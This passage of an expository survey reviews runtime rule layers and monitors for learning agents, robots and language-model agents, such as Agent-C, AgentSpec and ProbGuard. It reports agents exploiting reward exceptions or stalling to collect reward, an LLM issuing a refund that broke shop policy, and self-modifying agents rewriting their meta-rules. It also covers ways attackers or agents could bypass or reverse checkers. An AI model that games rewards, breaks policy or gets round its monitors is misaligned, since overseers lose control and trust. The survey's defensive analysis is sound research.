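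An agent that keeps learning might also find ways to exploit the exceptions. In one variation, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once he had broken the vegan rule. He broke it 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues argue that the extra rewards drew the agent into situations where a violation was unavoidable. This is plausible, and a serious concern if true, but the evidence is weak. The ordinary vegan rule had led to at most 43 violations, and a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance.

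The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, with a theory that rarely had more than 50 rules. Finding the least bad move took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114, so the supervisor is slowest when no available move complies with the rules. Neufeld and colleagues expect the delay to matter more in larger environments. Their design lets staff change the rules without retraining the agent. It also records the circumstances of each violation, and the researchers used these records to write new rules.

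Later work has moved the rules into the learning process. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds violation counting. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places obligations on an agent that otherwise maximises its reward, using a logic suited to uncertain outcomes, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms. The most recent paper in this line of work, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes an end-to-end pipeline for agents that follow norms.

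### Restraining bolts

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed another way to make a learning agent follow rules, which they named the restraining bolt after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A designer writes a condition in temporal logic and attaches a reward to it. During training, an automaton (a simple machine that moves between a few states) tracks whether the agent's behaviour so far satisfies the condition. The agent receives the reward when the condition is satisfied, and learns a policy that takes this reward into account.

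*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that this can backfire with conditional rules. In its example, a merchant starts in an area with bandits. It can fight its way out, collect ore and wood, and sell them at a market. It earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells. The rule is "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood", and the merchant receives `r` points for every step in which it doesn't break the rule.

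Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor `γ` per step. Three possible policies then have these values:

- **Obey:** collect and sell only the ore. `50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)`
- **Ignore the rule:** collect and sell both. `50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴`
- **Stall:** stay with the bandits for 15 failed attempts to escape, then lose 50 points. `r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵`

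The merchant prefers obeying the rule to ignoring it only if `r > 50 + 100γ⁶`, which means `r` must be more than 103.14 at the typical value `γ = 0.9`. But the merchant also earns points for not cutting wood when there is no tree nearby, so it can gain more by stalling. It prefers obeying to stalling only if `r` is less than 59.99, so no value of `r` meets both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the technique and punish violations. In the same example, stalling no longer earns anything, and any penalty above 103.14 points makes obeying the best of the three policies. They also handle duties that arise after a violation. In one version of the game, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The trained merchant hands over its goods in a dangerous area it can't avoid and stays out of a second, avoidable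 one.

Unlike the Pac-Man supervisor, a restraining bolt lets the agent plan ahead to comply with a rule. A merchant that has to reach the market by sunset learns to take a shorter route from the start. The bolt also adds no separate check after training. But the designer has to retrain the agent when a rule changes, and the agent will still break a rule if it expects to gain more than the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues set their penalties by trial and error. If the agent has learned the wrong behaviour, nothing stops it at runtime. A designer would probably want to train the agent not to disclose medical records and also keep a supervisor that blocks any disclosure the training failed to prevent.

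Shielding, another technique from safe reinforcement learning, blocks actions at runtime to keep the agent out of unsafe states. A program computes the shield from a temporal-logic condition before the agent starts work. Neufeld and colleagues chose to compute compliance during operation instead, so that the rules could change and because duties that arise after a violation are difficult to express in temporal logic.

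### SLEEC@run.time

The software that De Sanctis and colleagues built for the robot in the rehabilitation centre runs alongside a complete robot and gives it orders. It has three main components:

- The monitor takes readings from the robot's sensors and turns them into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the user is not exercising".
- The enforcer sends these conditions to a server that runs the rule model, an executable version of the SLEEC rules. The model returns the actions the rules require, such as "encourage the user".
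- The executor translates the required actions into tasks for the robot's behaviour manager, which normally schedules the robot's work. These tasks override anything the robot had already planned.

If a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the monitor reports that the patient is no longer exercising and has done too few repetitions. The rule model then returns "encourage the user", and the robot speaks. If the robot is in the middle of a movement, it must first reach a state where it can safely change what it is doing.

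Under the nine published rules, the enforcer receives the situation but not the robot's planned action. It can order the robot to refuse when someone asks for a patient's data. But if the robot's planner decides, without being asked, to tell a visitor about the patient's glucose level, the enforcer does nothing, because the rule on data sharing applies only to requests. A team could add the condition "the robot is about to disclose data", provided the robot reports its plans to the monitor.

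To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and listed the actions that the rules required in each. The software produced those actions in all 750. This is good evidence that it executes the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. A case that fell into the gap in the mealtime rule, for example, would still count as a success. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the result doesn't show whether a robot can recognise distress or REM sleep.

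For these tests, they ran the enforcement software on a workstation connected over Wi-Fi to a small wheeled robot. They measured these delays in milliseconds:

| What they timed | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | 1.68 | 1 | 64 |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 | 35 | 297 |
| Whole loop, from a change in conditions to the robot receiving an order | 76.1 | 63 | 104 |

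The enforcer's maximum exceeds that of the whole loop because the last row leaves out the many checks that end without an order. The rule model accounts for about 2 per cent of the mean delay, and most of the rest comes from passing data between programs and over the network. A delay of 76 milliseconds is negligible when the robot is encouraging a patient to exercise, though it could matter for a fast-moving machine.

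De Sanctis and colleagues also report a mean delay of 0.113 milliseconds for 250 cases on a laptop. That figure can hardly be right, since the rule model alone took 15 times as long on the workstation. They may have meant 0.113 seconds.

A second experiment measured how the delay grows with the number of rules. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with between 10 and 60 rules and between 2 and 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The rule model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07). About half of the rule sets took less than 300 milliseconds, including sets with around 300 clauses. The mean was 3 milliseconds for rule sets similar in size to the care robot's, and 15 milliseconds for sets similar in size to the largest published example they considered, a 39-rule set for a car.

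These times are low enough for the small rule sets that teams write by hand. On the fitted curve, however, each check would take nearly 18 times as long for a hospital with 1,200 clauses as for one with 300. A different implementation might scale better, since one pass through the rules is enough when every condition is known.

De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule, about exercise, on a humanoid robot called ARI. The robot took the correct action in each situation they demonstrated. This prototype did not yet support time limits, so it could not have followed the instruction to alert a nurse if a patient hasn't woken within five minutes.

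### Inside the agent or outside it

A check inside the agent can use information that a separate module usually lacks. Costantini's rules can refer to `goal(G)`, so before the robot speaks, they can drop its goal of telling visitors more to calm them. The Pac-Man supervisor receives only positions, states and possible moves. It gets no information that the policy is heading into a corridor where ghosts could trap it. A designer can have the agent report its goals and plans to an outside module, but the module then depends on those reports being complete. A learned policy may have no list of goals to report.

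The usual argument for a separate module is that a fault in the agent need not affect the check, but this depends on what the two share. Both Neufeld's supervisor and SLEEC@run.time rely on what the agent perceives. If the care robot's camera mistakes a visitor for a nurse, a checker on another computer receives the same mistake and permits the disclosure. To catch it, the checker would need its own source of information, such as a reader for staff badges. SLEEC@run.time also depends on the robot's behaviour manager to carry out the enforcer's decisions, so a fault there could stop a correct decision from taking effect.

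A separate module can also stop working, and the effect depends on what the agent does without it. Arkin's robot needs the governor's permission to fire, so it holds its fire if the governor crashes. A robot under SLEEC@run.time carries on with its ordinary tasks unless the enforcer orders otherwise. If the network fails when a visitor asks for medical data, the order to refuse may never arrive. It would be safer to require the enforcer's approval before the robot shares data, as Arkin does for firing. For emergencies, the robot should have a way to alert a nurse without the enforcer.

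Separation does more against tampering, especially by the agent itself. An agent that can rewrite its own program might change its meta-rules, by accident or because it has learned that doing so brings more reward. It can't change the rules of a checker on another machine if it has no write permission there. But it can still bypass the checker if it has direct access to the door lock, the screen or the network. The connections between modules also give outsiders new points of attack. In SLEEC@run.time, conditions and orders travel through a message broker, and an administrator can upload a new rule model while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues' experiments measured correctness and delay, but not resistance to attack.

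Designers can combine the two arrangements. In the care robot, an internal check could review new goals, because access to the agent's reasoning matters most there. A separate module could hold the permission to release records, because a disclosure is irreversible and the module can check the hospital's own list of staff and consents.

### Turning the ethical layer to harmful ends

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield argued that an ethical layer also gives whoever controls it considerable power over the robot. To protect people, a robot with a consequence engine has to predict how its actions will affect them and rank the outcomes. Someone who reverses the ranking gets a robot that uses the same predictions to harm people. In three experiments, they found it easy to turn a helpful robot into a competitive or aggressive one. They still favoured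 building ethical robots, but concluded that laws and oversight have to prevent misuse because engineering can't.

One reply is that people who want a harmful robot can build one without an ethics module. Ordinary robots already predict people's movements to avoid bumping into them. This reply weakens the claim that ethical robots create a new danger, but it doesn't answer the whole argument. A hospital's robot has access to patients and their records, and patients trust it. An attacker who changes a few of its rules gains that access and trust without having to build a robot.

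The argument also applies more strongly to governors that can give orders than to those that can only block actions. If an attacker reverses a governor that can only block actions, the robot may refuse to help or may do harmful things that its planner already proposes, but the governor can't add new ones. SLEEC@run.time can give orders that override the robot's plans, and it lets a hospital replace a bad rule quickly. An attacker could use the same feature to replace the rules and have the robot share every patient's data with anyone who asks.

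To reduce the risk, the enforcer could accept only rule sets that two authorised people have signed, and the hospital could keep a copy of every version the robot has used. These measures protect against an outsider or a single careless employee, but not against an owner or manufacturer who is entitled to change the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues write in their shorter paper, on the process, that SLEEC rules express socially recognised values and not the preferences of individual users, but in their longer paper they allow a team to adapt the rules to individual users. If a patient's family could ask for such a change, the hospital would have to decide which rules the family may alter, and Vanderelst and Winfield are right that no governor can make that decision.

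## Rule layers around language-model agents

Suppose the hospital replaces the care robot's planner with a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The model receives the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are programs it can ask to run. To look up a patient, it writes a tool call such as

`get_record(patient="Rossi", section="medication")`

A surrounding program runs the model's tool call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model answers in ordinary text.

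A language model has no statements such as `goal(G)` for a rule to refer to, and nobody can simply look up its goals in the billions of numbers that make it up. It may write out a plan, but it can depart from the plan at the next step. The rule layer therefore has to work with the tool calls, their arguments and results, and their order. This is easier in one respect than monitoring a Prolog program, because a tool call is already text that describes an action before it happens, so the designer doesn't need a naming scheme to write rules about it.

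Developers often put rules in the model's instructions instead, but the model may not follow them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an online shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal, the model tried to issue it. A layer outside the model can block such a call regardless of the model's reasoning.

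### Checking one call at a time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples is for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The model writes a `Transfer` call, and AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so if Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a new colleague, the user has to approve it first. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the model to reconsider. Actions that no rule covers go ahead, as in Costantini's procedure.

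The conditions are short Python programs, and much depends on how well they are written. One rule stops a household robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule alone covered 96 of the dangerous tasks in the tests, including pouring water onto a laptop.

In those tests, a simulated household robot without rules completed between 0 and 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The checks took about a millisecond, while the robot's tasks took almost ten seconds on average.

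The results for an agent that writes and runs code are less clear. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky requests and report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

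Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The tests are good evidence that a rule can stop a hazard somebody has described, but they provide little evidence about hazards nobody foresaw.

### Checking the order of calls

Some tool calls are acceptable only after others. For example, a shop's agent may read out an order only after the customer has proved who they are. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had restored limited access to a model, with its sequences of actions monitored.

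Kamath and colleagues built a system for such rules, Agent-C. In shortened form, their rule for reading an order is

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
  f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

Before the agent reads order `o`, it must have looked up a customer by email, and that customer must own the order. `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call, and `state(...)` looks up a fact in the shop's database. `True` means that the rule applies to every order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, roughly as

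`for every t: if the call at t reads order o,`
`then for some t' < t: the call at t' identified the owner of o`

Costantini's A-ILTL also describes sequences, but Agent-C applies its rules while the model is still producing its next action:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts in the database that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
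4. If they can, the call runs.
5. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With a model whose internal probabilities are accessible, it can go back to the start of the tool call. With most commercial models, it has to submit the whole conversation again.
6. After a limited number of failed attempts, it records an error and the model continues from there.

The third step tests whether the trace could still satisfy the rules. This matters for `after` rules, such as one requiring an agent that opens a file to close it later. While the file is open, the agent can still comply. But Agent-C can't make the model close the file, and if the model stops before doing so, the run ends in an error state. The proof that complete runs obey the rules covers only those that end without such an error.

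Kamath and colleagues report 100 per cent conformance and 0 per cent harm for Agent-C. They tested it on τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, using 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They added 17 hostile tasks for each business, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and ran every task three times. The table gives percentages, and "completed" counts only tasks that the agent finished without breaking a rule.

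| Business and model | Rule layer | Conformance | Completed | Harm in hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | none | 35.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 79.3 | 38.7 | 0 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 35.8 | 0 |
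| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | none | 71.3 | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 42.8 | 0 |

Agent-C refuses any call that breaks a rule, so its design comes close to guaranteeing perfect conformance. The researchers translated the companies' policies into those rules by hand, and the solver would not detect a mistake in the translation. They counted harm only when the agent completed a sequence of calls they had listed as malicious, so a harmful sentence in its reply wouldn't count. The 17 tasks per business are also a small sample of what a determined attacker might try.

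The completion figures are more informative. Some improvement follows from the definition, because a task does not count as completed if the agent breaks a rule. An agent that broke the rules in 62 per cent of its tasks could therefore have completed at most 38 per cent. But Qwen3-32B completed 53 per cent of the shop tasks with Agent-C, so it must have succeeded at many tasks where it would otherwise have broken a rule. AgentSpec did slightly better in the airline tasks. Its scores also depend on how Kamath and colleagues wrote the policies in it. AgentSpec's conditions can inspect the agent's whole history, so a programmer could write at least some of the same ordering rules in Python.

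Agent-C's extra checks and repeated attempts take time. The average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a rule layer.

Some of the policies in the test require the customer's confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records it in the trace. The model itself calls this tool, which matters for any rule about consent. If the model calls it after the customer says "let me think about it", the trace contains a confirmation and the rule is satisfied, even though the customer hasn't agreed.

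### Predicting an unsafe state

Both systems can act too late when danger builds up gradually. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes it hasn't broken the rule, but if it is carrying groceries in from the street, it probably will. ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe and intervenes when the probability is too low. Its basic rule is

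`AG ¬unsafe`, with an intervention if `P(safe | s) < θ`

`AG` means "on every path, always", `s` is the current state, and `θ` is a threshold that the designer chooses.

To estimate the probability, a domain expert first chooses the facts that define a state, such as whether the stove is on. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in past runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The probability of moving from `s` to `s'` is

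`(n(s,s') + 1) / (n(s) + k)`

where `n(s,s')` is the number of times the agent made this move, `n(s)` is the number of moves it made from `s`, and `k` is the number of states it could move to. Adding one keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet.

In an invented case, the care robot has a record on its screen and a visitor is in the room. In 100 earlier cases, its next step was to close the record 80 times, leave things as they were 15 times, and read the record aloud 5 times. The estimated probabilities are 81/103, 16/103 and 6/103. If closing the record ends the episode, the robot will eventually disclose the record with probability 6/(81 + 6), or 6.9 per cent, so it stays safe with probability 93.1 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 lets the robot continue, while 0.95 triggers an intervention, even though the robot would have closed the record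 in most such cases. The episode must also have an end, because a robot that kept reopening the record forever would almost certainly disclose it at some point, and the predicted probability of staying safe would be zero from the start.

ProbGuard's mildest intervention adds a warning to the model's prompt, which the model may ignore. In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent kept 80 per cent of its original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. The delay was less than 50 milliseconds.

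ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest would be too late for a driver to use. ProbGuard learned each Markov chain from only 30 runs, far fewer than its statistical guarantee requires, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

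### Permissions with duties attached

Rules that permit or block calls leave out duties that follow from a permitted action. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use deontic concepts to express these. Their prototype, AgenticRei, reduces each tool call to an actor, an action and a resource, and looks for rules that match. One rule forbids any agent to read protected health information (PHI), a legal category in the United States. Without the prefixes that show where each term is defined, the rule is

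```
Proh_ReadPHI a Prohibition ;
  actor AnyActor ;
  action ReadAction ;
  constraint IsPHIResource .
```

A separate file lists which kinds of documents count as PHI. If the agent tries to read a treatment plan, AgenticRei blocks the call because the file lists treatment plans as PHI. If the hospital adds genetic test results to the list, the prohibition covers them too. A designer could group actions in the same way, so that one rule against disclosure would cover both `share` and `display`.

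As written, the rule also blocks an assistant that works for the patient's own nurse. The designer would have to add a permission for treating staff and give it priority over the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues show how such priorities work with an agent that makes payments:

- A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments on its own.
- A permission with higher priority allows such a payment if the treasury has approved it.
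- The permission creates an obligation to report the payment to the authorities within 15 days.
- A dispensation cancels this obligation if the other party is legally exempt from reporting.

AgenticRei records the obligation and can alert someone if the agent misses the deadline, but it can't make the model file the report. This obligation follows from a permitted action, unlike a contrary-to-duty obligation.

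AgenticRei blocks anything no rule permits, and each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues report no tests on a benchmark of agent tasks, so there are no violation or completion rates to compare with Agent-C's. The prototype only simulates checking that an approval is genuine.

PCAS, which Palumbo and colleagues published in 2026, expresses policies in a form of Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. A rule of this kind might be

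`blocked(Call) :- reads(Call, Doc), kind_of(Doc, phi), not approved(Call).`

Joshi and colleagues object that PCAS lacks obligations, priorities between rules and reasoning about classes. The last objection seems weak, at least for simple hierarchies, which Datalog can handle with one more rule, `kind_of(X, Z) :- kind_of(X, Y), kind_of(Y, Z)`.

### Rules written by language models

Few hospitals employ people who can write rules in any of these notations, so several researchers have had language models write them. For AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 three sample rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some were too narrow, for instance protecting only the configuration files in the examples, and others were too broad. A rule meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, which also stopped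 the robot from watering plants.

The paper describes its figure of 95.56 per cent for the household robot in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, it is precision, the share of blocked actions that were really dangerous. In the evaluation, it is the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which is usually called recall. That description is wrong if the reported recall of 70.96 per cent is correct. If the abstract is correct, few of the blocked actions were safe, but the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous ones.

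Kamath and colleagues had more success when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C rules. When the small model Qwen3-8B was the agent, these rules produced the same conformance and completion rates as the hand-written ones, although they included some unnecessary checks. The policy already stated fairly exactly what the agent had to do and in what order. To translate "respect the patient's dignity", the model would have to decide what that means on a ward, and neither test covers that kind of decision.

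### How much of this is ethics

Most of the rules in these papers protect safety, security or a company's interests. The rule about pouring prevents damage and electric shocks, and the reporting duty for payments comes from banking law. In AgentSpec's tests, the category closest to an ethical principle is perhaps biased code, where the rules flagged 27 of 30 programs. Identifying a customer before reading an order protects privacy, but it also protects the shop from fraud.

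The refund example shows that company policy and ethics can diverge. Kamath and colleagues call the customer malicious, but she wants to return her own purchases and have the money sent to her own PayPal account. The shop has good reason to refuse, because refunds to a different account make fraud easier. Still, an agent that granted her request would have broken a company rule without obviously wronging anyone. The same rule layer could just as easily enforce a rule against telling customers about their legal right to a refund.

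None of these papers describes consulting the people affected, as Townsend and colleagues' method requires, though nothing in the notations rules it out. Consider the principle that an agent must not disclose personal data without consent. Suppose the hospital's agent can send messages and look up consent in a register. In Agent-C's notation, the rule might be

```
before(
  send_message(to=r1, about=p1), p1 != "none",
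  c:check_consent(patient=p2, recipient=r2),
  p1 == p2 && r1 == r2 && output(c) == "granted"
)
```

Before the agent sends a message about a patient, it must have found that the patient agreed to share data with this recipient. The condition `p1 != "none"` allows messages that concern no patient, such as one about visiting hours. The rule reliably stops the agent from emailing Ms Rossi's results to her brother if the agent never checked for consent, but it loses a good deal of the principle:

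| In the principle | In the rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Call `send_message` | The agent tells the brother in an ordinary reply, which isn't a tool call |
| Personal data | The model fills in `about` | The model writes "the lady in room 4 has started dialysis" and enters "none" |
| Consent | The register once returned "granted" | Ms Rossi agreed to share her discharge date, and the agent sends her diagnosis |
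| Without consent | No earlier check succeeded | Ms Rossi is unconscious, and the agent can't tell the ambulance crew about her allergies |

The rule also accepts outdated checks. Suppose the agent checks the register at 9:00 and Ms Rossi withdraws her consent at 11:00. A message at 11:05 still satisfies the rule because the agent made a successful check earlier. The designer can fix this by having Agent-C look up the current consent with a `state` condition when the agent tries to send the message.

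The hospital could close some of the other gaps by sending every reply through `send_message`, recording what each consent covers, and adding an exception for emergencies. Deciding whether a text contains personal data is harder. A second language model could check each outgoing message, but the rule would then depend on that model's classification, and the formal proof would no longer cover the part most likely to fail.

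### Whether the action is justified

An agent can satisfy every rule and still have no good reason to act. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard, among others, in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*. For example, a coding agent might change a function without looking at the other parts of the program that use it. The change breaks no safety rule, but the agent doesn't know enough to justify it. Similarly, an agent on a hospital ward might read one ambiguous note and tell a doctor that a patient refused her medication.

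Xu and colleagues' remedy, ECLoop, requires the agent to gather evidence before it edits code or submits its work:

1. A language model reads the task and proposes what the agent should examine first, such as every function that calls the one to be changed.
2. ECLoop links each condition to actual files and functions, and drops those it can't link.
3. The agent investigates freely, while ECLoop records what it has opened, searched and run.
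4. When the agent proposes an edit, ECLoop holds it if relevant conditions are unmet, and tells the agent what is missing. It can do this only a limited number of times.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two models and two agent programs. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. GPT-5-mini gained the most, rising from 56.2 to 68.0 per cent. The agents also produced and read less text overall, because they wasted less effort on unsupported changes.

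ECLoop differs from Agent-C less than the criticism suggests. "Identify the customer before reading the order" already requires the agent to gather evidence, and many of ECLoop's conditions would fit in a `before` rule. ECLoop differs in using a new set of conditions for every task. Its record shows only that the agent opened a file, which the agent may still have misunderstood.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, similarly criticize systems such as AgentSpec for applying hand-written rules without tracking which steps of a task are finished, blocked or cancelled. If someone asks the hospital's agent whether it has told Ms Rossi's brother about her discharge, the agent might send him the message again. The consent rule allows this because Ms Rossi has consented.

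Their remedy is a record of the task outside the model. The agent's own model extracts the steps and their order from the user's instructions, and a step counts as done only when there is a receipt for it. A gate then refuses any action that would repeat a finished step, carry out a cancelled one or start one too early. Zhang and colleagues compared this gate with weaker ways of using task records, with the model Qwen3-235B and no reasoning before each reply:

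| What the agent receives | Episodes without any error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction derived from the record at each turn | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong actions | 98% |

In one episode, the model repeated a step that the checklist had already marked as done. When the model could reason before each reply, the gate no longer did significantly better than the instruction alone. On a set of airline tasks, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent, but it made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's policy.

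In another test, PM-Bench, however, the agent had to recognise from free text when it was time to do something, and enforcing the gate's judgement made a smaller model perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. A hospital could therefore reasonably use a gate to check whether the agent has already sent a message or whether the register contains a consent. It should be more careful about using one to judge whether a remark would distress a patient, because a gate that misjudges the remark will block it even when the agent was right.

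## What a monitor can and cannot establish

A monitor can check whether a register contains a patient's consent because the entry already exists when the agent acts. Other principles depend on what the agent does later, or on how it would treat somebody else, and the trace so far may not settle them. Suppose the care robot has this record of an afternoon with Ms Rossi:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
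| 14:00 | Ms Rossi agrees that her daughter may see her medication list |
| 14:05 | The robot shows the list to the daughter |
| 14:10 | A test result for Ms Rossi arrives |
| 14:30 | The robot shows the list to Ms Rossi's brother |
| 15:30 | The robot tells Ms Rossi her result |

The hospital wants to know whether the robot follows four principles:

- Never share a patient's data without consent.
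- Eventually tell Ms Rossi her result.
- Tell her the result within an hour.
- Treat patients alike.

### Safety, liveness and three verdicts

The consent principle is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen. A violation occurs at a definite moment, here 14:30, and the robot cannot undo it. "Eventually tell Ms Rossi her result" is a liveness property, which means that something good must happen at some point. The robot can still comply however long it has delayed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define both kinds of property for finite and infinite runs in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, where `P(σ)` means that the run `σ` has the property.

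- **Safety:** if `P(σ)` is false, then `σ` has a finite beginning `σ'` such that `P(τ)` is false for every run `τ` that starts with `σ'`.
- **Liveness:** for every finite `σ` there is a run `τ` that starts with `σ` and for which `P(τ)` is true.

The one-hour limit makes the duty to tell Ms Rossi a safety property. If the robot hasn't told her by 15:10, nothing that happens later can make up for the delay.

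Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed a version of linear temporal logic in which a monitor has three possible verdicts. A property is satisfied if it holds however the run continues, violated if it fails however the run continues, and undecided otherwise. On Ms Rossi's trace the verdicts develop as follows:

| Principle | 14:20 | 14:40 | 15:15 | 15:35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never share without consent | undecided | violated | violated | violated |
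| Eventually tell her | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| Tell her within an hour | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
| Treat patients alike | no verdict possible | no verdict possible | no verdict possible | no verdict possible |

A monitor can't judge the consent principle "satisfied" while the robot is in service, because the robot might still share something without consent tomorrow. To get a positive verdict, the hospital has to limit the period the principle covers, as A-ILTL's intervals do. In the forerunner of A-ILTL, Costantini and colleagues count a rule as verified if it has held over the whole interval or, when the interval is still running, "up to now". This gives "satisfied" and "undecided" rules the same verdict. At 14:20, the robot would report that the consent rule holds, although it would break the rule ten minutes later.

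A monitor can at least reach the verdict "satisfied" on the duty to tell Ms Rossi this one result. It can never reach a verdict on a general duty to tell patients every new result eventually, because the robot can always make up for a delay and another result can always arrive. Computer scientists call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. The general duty is not monitorable in this sense, but it becomes so with a limit of one hour per result, because one late result is enough for a violation.

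Adding a deadline changes the principle, but it usually brings the rule closer to what people meant. "Eventually" would allow the robot to wait for years, which nobody who wrote the principle had in mind. The choice of an hour is still somewhat arbitrary, and the designer may need an exception for a patient who is asleep.

### Comparing patients

Judging whether the robot treats patients alike requires more than one run. Suppose each run covers one patient's request for water, and the robot brings it after either 2 or 12 minutes. A robot that always takes 2 minutes treats Ms Rossi and Mr Bianchi alike, and so does one that always takes 12. To accept both robots, a test that examines runs one at a time must accept either delay for either patient, so it also accepts a robot that brings water to Ms Rossi in 2 minutes and to Mr Bianchi in 12.

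Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* defines a policy as a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs, and reserves the word "property" for conditions that each run meets or fails by itself. Its example of a policy that isn't a property is a restriction on information flow, which limits what people can infer from a system's behaviour. The care robot might tell visitors "there's no news" when a patient has no new diagnosis, and "I can't discuss that" when there is one. Neither answer contains medical data, but a visitor who knows both can work out what the second one means. Whether the second answer gives anything away depends on what the robot would have said in other circumstances.

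A log that covers both patients can show that Mr Bianchi waited longer on average, but he may have called at busier times, and the log has no record of how long he would have waited in Ms Rossi's place. Developers can investigate this before deployment by running the robot twice in a simulated ward and changing only the patient.

The hospital could also adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can check on each run, such as "bring water within 2 minutes". If the robot complies, no two patients' waits differ by more than 2 minutes. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow similarly enforce a policy that implies the desired one but isn't equivalent to it. But the stricter rule also forbids harmless behaviour, such as taking 12 minutes to bring water to every patient.

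### What halting can prevent

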